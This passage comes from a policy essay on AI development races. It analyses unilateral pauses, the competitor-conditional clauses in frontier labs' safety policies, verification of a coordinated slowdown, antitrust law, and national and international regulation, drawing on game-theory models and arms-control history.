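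If a careful developer leads by two weeks and pauses for six, the first dangerous model arrives two weeks later than it would have, and the careless rival builds it. In general, the delay equals the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. The rival gains six weeks on the careful developer however long the lead was. This raises the rival's payoff, because it is more likely to win customers, investment or the whole race, but total harm probably rises only when the pause lets the rival finish first.

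The rival's actual speed could also change. Investors and researchers might move to the rival if it looks likely to win, which would speed it up. But it might also slow down, because it feels less pressure to move quickly or because the leader is publishing and releasing less for it to copy. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, which implies that a leader who slows down removes some of that pressure. The pauses of 2026 were too short and recent to show which effect is larger.

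If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right and Anthropic's six-week delay sets back its own progress by only a few days, its rivals gain only a few days on it, but everyone else also gets very little extra time to prepare. OpenAI's pauses that autumn would have further reduced the ground Anthropic lost, since Anthropic was slowing down just after one of its closest competitors had.

### Whether one developer can move the others

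Amodei calls his main argument for acting alone a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He describes a similar effect on customers and the media. If this works for pauses, a company that slows down loses some ground but makes its rivals more likely to slow down too.

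Anthropic's experience with outside evaluators offers some support for this argument. In September Amodei committed the company to giving embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. Later that month, the White House accord called for similar steps from the major developers, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The order of events fits the argument, but the companies also faced political pressure after several safety incidents, so it isn't clear how much Anthropic's example contributed. Embedding evaluators also delays a company much less than pausing does, which makes it easier to copy.

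*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that its safety standards are too low to make this worthwhile. Amodei says that a company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards when it is in the lead, but he concedes that it can still do so to some extent from behind. A company that gives up its lead would therefore lose only part of this influence.

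#### When stopping alone is a bad bet

In the same discussion of Anthropic's delay, a commenter called RogerDearnaley argued against a unilateral halt. A careful developer might think things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. If it stops and someone else builds the AI, the chance of a good outcome falls from 80% to 60% by its own estimate.

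This calculation ignores the possibilities that a developer that keeps racing might not win and that one that stops might persuade others to slow down. Suppose a coordinated slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. A developer certain to win the race should then stop only if stopping has at least a 57% chance of bringing about the slowdown. But if the developer has a one-in-three chance of winning, continuing gives about a 67% chance of a good outcome, and stopping is the better choice if it has more than a 19% chance of bringing about the slowdown.

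The percentages are guesses, but they show where people who accept the same risks can disagree. A developer confident in both its lead and its carefulness has a strong reason to continue. One that expects to lose anyway gives up much less by stopping, though its decision may also attract less attention.

Governments may respond to restraint more than competitors do. Lifland wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations would follow, and if they failed, development would resume as slowly as possible. A single company's pause would be a weaker signal, since its government has not agreed to anything and its American rivals can keep building. But it could help legislators demand a slowdown, because they could answer the claim that slowing down is impossible by pointing to a leading company that has done it. Amodei's November essay uses Anthropic's example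 this way, presenting its voluntary steps alongside a proposal for laws that would bind its competitors too. Promises that depend on what rivals do, and ways to check them, could reduce the risk of going first.

### Safety measures that only careful developers adopt

Safety research faces a similar problem. If researchers develop a new test that takes a month, careful developers may add a month to their schedules while careless ones skip it. In the race game, this widens the speed advantage of unsafe development. Raising s from 1.5 to 2 increases a defector's payoff against a safe rival from 2.4 to about 2.7, so the gain from defecting rises from 1.4 to about 1.7.

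Research that makes existing precautions cheaper and faster has the opposite effect. If it halves their cost c from 1 to 0.5 and reduces s from 1.5 to 1.2, the gain from defecting falls to about 0.7, and the defector's payoff against a safe rival falls to about 2.2. Researchers who expect only the most careful companies to use their work might therefore do more good by speeding up an existing test than by inventing a new one.

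The model can't settle that choice because its safe developers never have disasters, so a new test could not prevent one. Outside the model, a slow test may be well worth the time if it stops a careful company from releasing a dangerous AI model. Its results may also persuade a government to require the test everywhere. Amodei expects published risk analyses to improve public oversight, and rivals can adopt a published method without paying for the research behind it. The argument that safety research slows only careful developers is strongest when a method is expensive, the company keeps the results private and nobody requires others to use it.

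Some precautions also make it harder for rivals to catch up. One purpose of Anthropic's delay was to improve the security around its model weights. A careless competitor could spend that time training its own model, but the added security makes it harder for that competitor to steal Anthropic's finished model and skip much of the development work.

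## Commitments conditional on rivals, and the checking they need

A developer that expects to lose ground by holding back alone can make a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back only while specified rivals accept or keep the same terms. This limits how far the developer can fall behind, and it gives rivals less to gain from racing on, because the developer will then start racing again. But to apply the commitment, the developer has to know what its rivals are doing.

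### The companies' competitor clauses

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix of three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the speed of AI progress.

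| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
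| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it works significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to race is likely to be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to pause.

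The appendix doesn't name anyone to decide whether a situation has arisen. Elsewhere, the policy gives questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, who also judges with the chief executive whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the risk report must set out what the company knows about its competitors, and must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent governance body. Outsiders must review the report only if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for a review.

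In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace the history of the escape clauses in earlier versions of the policy. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let it do so whenever another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Both versions started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to go further only if its competitors do or if it is clearly ahead. Williams and Freund think this is better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not honour, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

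The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strict safeguards by default, but lets OpenAI relax them if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's leadership decides, with advice from an internal safety group. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, so the clause may have changed.

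Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of February 2025, is vaguer. It presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The clause sets no standard of evidence and doesn't specify how many other developers would have to adopt them.

### How one defector releases everyone

Suppose six developers each promise to hold back unless they find that one of the other five is racing, and all six keep their word. Each developer has to judge five rivals, which makes 30 judgements. If each judgement has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a violation, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer starts racing by mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With an error rate of 1%, it is still 26%. The developer that made the mistake would then be a real defector, and the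 others would be free to race too.

In practice the companies' errors would be correlated, because they hear the same rumours. There would be fewer separate mistakes, but each would release several companies from their commitments at once. A single inspector trusted by all six would need to make only six judgements, and at a 5% error rate the chance of at least one false alarm would fall from 79% to 26%.

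A promise that starts lax and tightens only when rivals are shown to be careful has the opposite problem. Suppose a company has five rivals, all careful, and a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It will have strong evidence about all five only 17% of the time, so the promise will usually have no effect. A company that would rather race also has little reason to look for evidence that would oblige it to wait.

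Governments have the same difficulty. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors into their bases. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. Both countries were then free to build such missiles again. American officials also complained that China had never joined the treaty and could build as many as it liked.

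### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the race game described in the previous section. Before the race, each of two developers can offer to commit to safe development, and the promise binds only if both offer. If one then breaks the promise, the other or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that never promised faces no penalty.

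The model includes a conditional type of developer. It stays safe with a partner that has also committed, races against one that has not, and punishes one that breaks its commitment. The payoffs from the earlier race, with a prize of 10,000, show why this type can succeed.

| | 10% risk of disaster | 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to commit, rival always safe | 137.2 | 61.0 |
| Refuse to commit, rival conditional | 69.3 | 30.8 |
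| Both commit and stay safe | 51.0 | 51.0 |

The conditional promise halves what a refuser earns. At a 60% risk, committing becomes the better choice, provided that making the commitment itself costs little. At a 10% risk, refusing is still more profitable, so both developers refuse and race. Han and colleagues count this as a good outcome because the two developers earn more at such a low risk when both race, though that comparison again leaves out harm to the public.

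The researchers then simulated a population in which developers copy whoever is earning more. Openly unsafe developers dominated at low risk. Over a range of higher risks, safety is better for both developers but racing would normally win, and conditional developers took over in the lower part of that range. At higher risks still, most developers stayed safe without promising anything.

Punishing a cheat must not slow the honest developer too much. In one version, punishment slows the cheat from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher moves faster than the cheat. In another, it slows the cheat by the same amount but stops the punisher completely, and some developers that promise and then cheat can survive. If an outside institution does the punishing, the honest developer isn't slowed at all. But if the institution slows the cheat by only half a step, the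 cheat still moves as fast as a safe developer, and safety improves less in the simulations.

The model assumes that a developer always learns of a violation after one round, but detecting violations is the hardest part of a real agreement. The model also pairs developers, so one that refuses to commit releases only its partner from the promise. If the promise depended on the whole industry committing, one refusal would release everyone. Carrying out the threat to match a violation is also dangerous, because two developers then cut corners instead of one.

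### How likely detection has to be

If G is what a cheat gains before any penalty, q is the chance of detection and F is the penalty, an agreement deters cheating when

q × F > G

The chance of detection must therefore be greater than G/F. With a penalty of 200, a gain of 20 requires a chance above 10%, and a gain of 100 requires one above 50%. If the gain is 250, even certain detection is not enough.

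The chance of detection also depends on how long the cheating lasts. Inspectors with a 5% chance of noticing a secret programme each month have a 71% chance of discovering it within two years, but only about 10% within two months. To have a 50% chance within two months, they would need a 29% chance each month. This matters for AI because a lead of a few months may be decisive. The penalty may also shrink over time, since it is hard to punish a company or country that has already won.

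Inspectors also make false accusations. Suppose 5 of 100 developers are cheating, and inspectors catch half of the cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of the honest developers. They will make about seven accusations, and only about a third will be correct. Automatic punishment would then fall mostly on honest developers, so an agreement needs some way to confirm a suspicion before anybody acts on it.

### Cheating when others have disarmed

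Around 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling and the engineer Jerome Wiesner, who later advised President Kennedy on science, argued that inspection has to become stricter as countries disarm. If two countries have 1,000 missiles each, one that hides another 20 gains an advantage of 2%. If they have 20 each, hiding another 20 doubles the cheat's arsenal. If both are supposed to have none, the cheat is the only one with any. In the terms above, compliance by others raises G. If G grows from 20 to 100 while the penalty stays at 200, the chance of detection has to rise from 10% to 50% to deter cheating.

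A total ban is easier to check than a limit. An inspector who sees one missile learns very little if the treaty allows 1,000, but under a total ban that missile proves a violation. Disarmament can therefore raise the chance of getting caught as well as the reward for cheating, and the agreement becomes harder to keep only if the reward grows faster.

#### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and signed it, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which was founded soon afterwards and presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists tried to make strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics.

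The convention had no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions within a year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned far more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Proof took over a decade, so the expected penalty for cheating was close to zero and even a small gain would have made it worthwhile.

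The Soviet programme's growth after 1972 fits the argument that a treaty raises the value of cheating. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty did not cause it to disarm. It also kept its nuclear weapons, which limited what the Soviet Union could gain from a monopoly on biological ones. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the programme describes a Soviet belief that the Americans were secretly continuing their own work. Officials who believed this were not trying to exploit American disarmament. Soviet scientists had also promoted military research as a way to catch up with the West in molecular biology, an aim that did not depend on the treaty.

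The treaty may still have made the weapons more effective, because countries that trusted it had less reason to stockpile vaccines or prepare for an attack. But there is little evidence that this motivated Soviet leaders. The history is better evidence that the treaty failed to stop the programme than that it made the programme more attractive. It also shows how mistakenly believing that others are cheating can undermine an agreement, as in the example of the six developers.

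### Checking an AI slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* proposed building the means for a coordinated slowdown. The company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way everyone could verify, but it did not promise to. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic acknowledged that the necessary verification methods did not yet exist.

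It also explained why these methods would be hard to build. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose equipment. A developer that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. Schelling and Wiesner made the same argument about missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

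More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

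In September, state legislators called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The signatories had sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California, and they warned that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

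#### What inspectors could see

The largest training runs use tens of thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months, in data centres too big to hide from satellites. But companies use similar chips to serve customers, so an outsider who measures a data centre's electricity use can't easily tell whether it is training a new model or running an existing one.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a possible solution, in which chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare a sample of these fingerprints with the developer's account of its training. They would also need to know who owns the chips, because a developer could otherwise keep some out of the scheme.

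People inside the company can see more than outsiders can. In September Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development. An evaluator could use these logs to find an unexplained training run, unless the company had left it out.

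Suppose evaluators have a 30% chance each month of noticing a forbidden run at a site they can visit, and a 5% chance at one they don't know about. The run takes two months, and the penalty is again 200.

| | Known site | Secret site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection within two months | 51% | 10% |
| Largest gain that the penalty can deter | 102 | 20 |

A developer that meant to cheat would use a secret site, so better access to known sites would do little to stop it. The designers of a slowdown would therefore have to track advanced chips as well as place evaluators in offices, and protect employees who report projects the evaluators have not seen.

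Research is harder to monitor than training. A pause that covers only large training runs, like Anthropic's delay, lets scientists keep improving their methods with small models. Banning that research too would require far more intrusive checks and would probably stop some safety work, because the two kinds of research often use the same experiments.

OpenAI has instead suggested requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed levels of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's decision to publish its models' perplexity scores over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI wants to use it with other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Capability is easier to define than effort, but a company could withhold scores for its strongest model,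 so inspectors would still need to know which models exist. OpenAI has not yet specified the first threshold or how a developer would pass it.

### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has this form, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

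Felstead applies the law to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model failed, its developer and any others with similar models would pause until they had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because nobody has agreed to anything. A contract between the companies is much riskier. They might do better to sign separate contracts with a single auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses, but one company's failure would still stop another from releasing its model.

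Clauses on inspections or penalties would help make an agreement work, but they also make it easier to attack in court because they are strong evidence that competitors have made a binding deal. A safety justification might not protect the agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected one from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to dangerous work. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks judges might treat catastrophic risks from AI more sympathetically, but a company would have to risk years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general to find out.

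Competitor clauses like Anthropic's are legally safer because each company writes its own policy, but even a public offer can lead to an antitrust case. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts that had used an investor call to announce the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. A promise to pause for safety is very different from an offer to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to word the promise vaguely, which would make it less useful to rivals deciding whether to join.

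The commission and the Justice Department have asked for public comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. Clear guidance could reduce the risk, although it would not bind private plaintiffs. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for governments to help companies coordinate and monitor one another. The state legislators' request does not give the companies legal protection, because it does not change federal law.

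### What a binding law changes

If Congress required developers to stop at a certain threshold, obeying would not be a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also apply to companies that would never have signed an agreement. Each developer could worry less about its domestic rivals, because the government would be responsible for checking them and could impose larger penalties than competitors can.

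The size of those penalties still matters. If a company expects a 50% chance of a fine worth 3% of its revenue, the fine deters only violations that would gain it less than 1.5% of revenue. California's maximum of $1 million deters almost nothing that a leading developer would find tempting, though bad publicity adds to the penalty. Blocking a model from release is a much heavier penalty because it removes most of the income the company hoped to earn from it. But the company may still be able to use the model for its own research, which is a large part of what it would gain by getting ahead.

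#### Laws in force and bills in Congress

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can impose the same maximum fines as for breaking the labelling rules, and order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The law applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, but a developer can largely avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. The law also doesn't limit how fast any company may develop AI.

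The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

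The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, addresses the race most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in such a close race, and developers might speed up before the limits took effect.

Amodei's proposals have grown stricter during the year. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared advanced models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block any that failed independent tests. By November he also wanted speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes letting a federal law override stronger state laws or protect companies from lawsuits. Lawsuits can make a careless company pay for the harm it causes, but they work poorly against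 a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it.

#### Developers outside the law

A national law leaves foreign developers free to continue, and it may raise their payoff by holding back their strongest competitors. Amodei estimates, in a passage from his November essay quoted by StanislavKrym, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead were six months, a one-year halt under American law would delay the first dangerous model by only six months, and a Chinese company would build it. Lifland wants an international agreement because the lead is this short.

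A government can influence foreign developers through things they need, such as chips or access to its market. Amodei proposes that democracies share chips and chip-making equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, and invite other countries to join if they meet the group's standards. He supports three bills on chip controls, which Congress was considering alongside its annual defence bill in early December. If such controls kept the Chinese company in the example from finishing for another six months, the American pause would delay the first dangerous model by the full year.

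Chip controls could also make an agreement harder to reach. China would have to admit inspectors or accept other monitoring, and it may be less willing to do so while the United States is trying to hold back its industry. But American negotiators could offer relief from the controls in return. Without an agreement, even a binding American law might not last, because Congress would face pressure to repeal it as soon as a foreign developer seemed about to take the lead.
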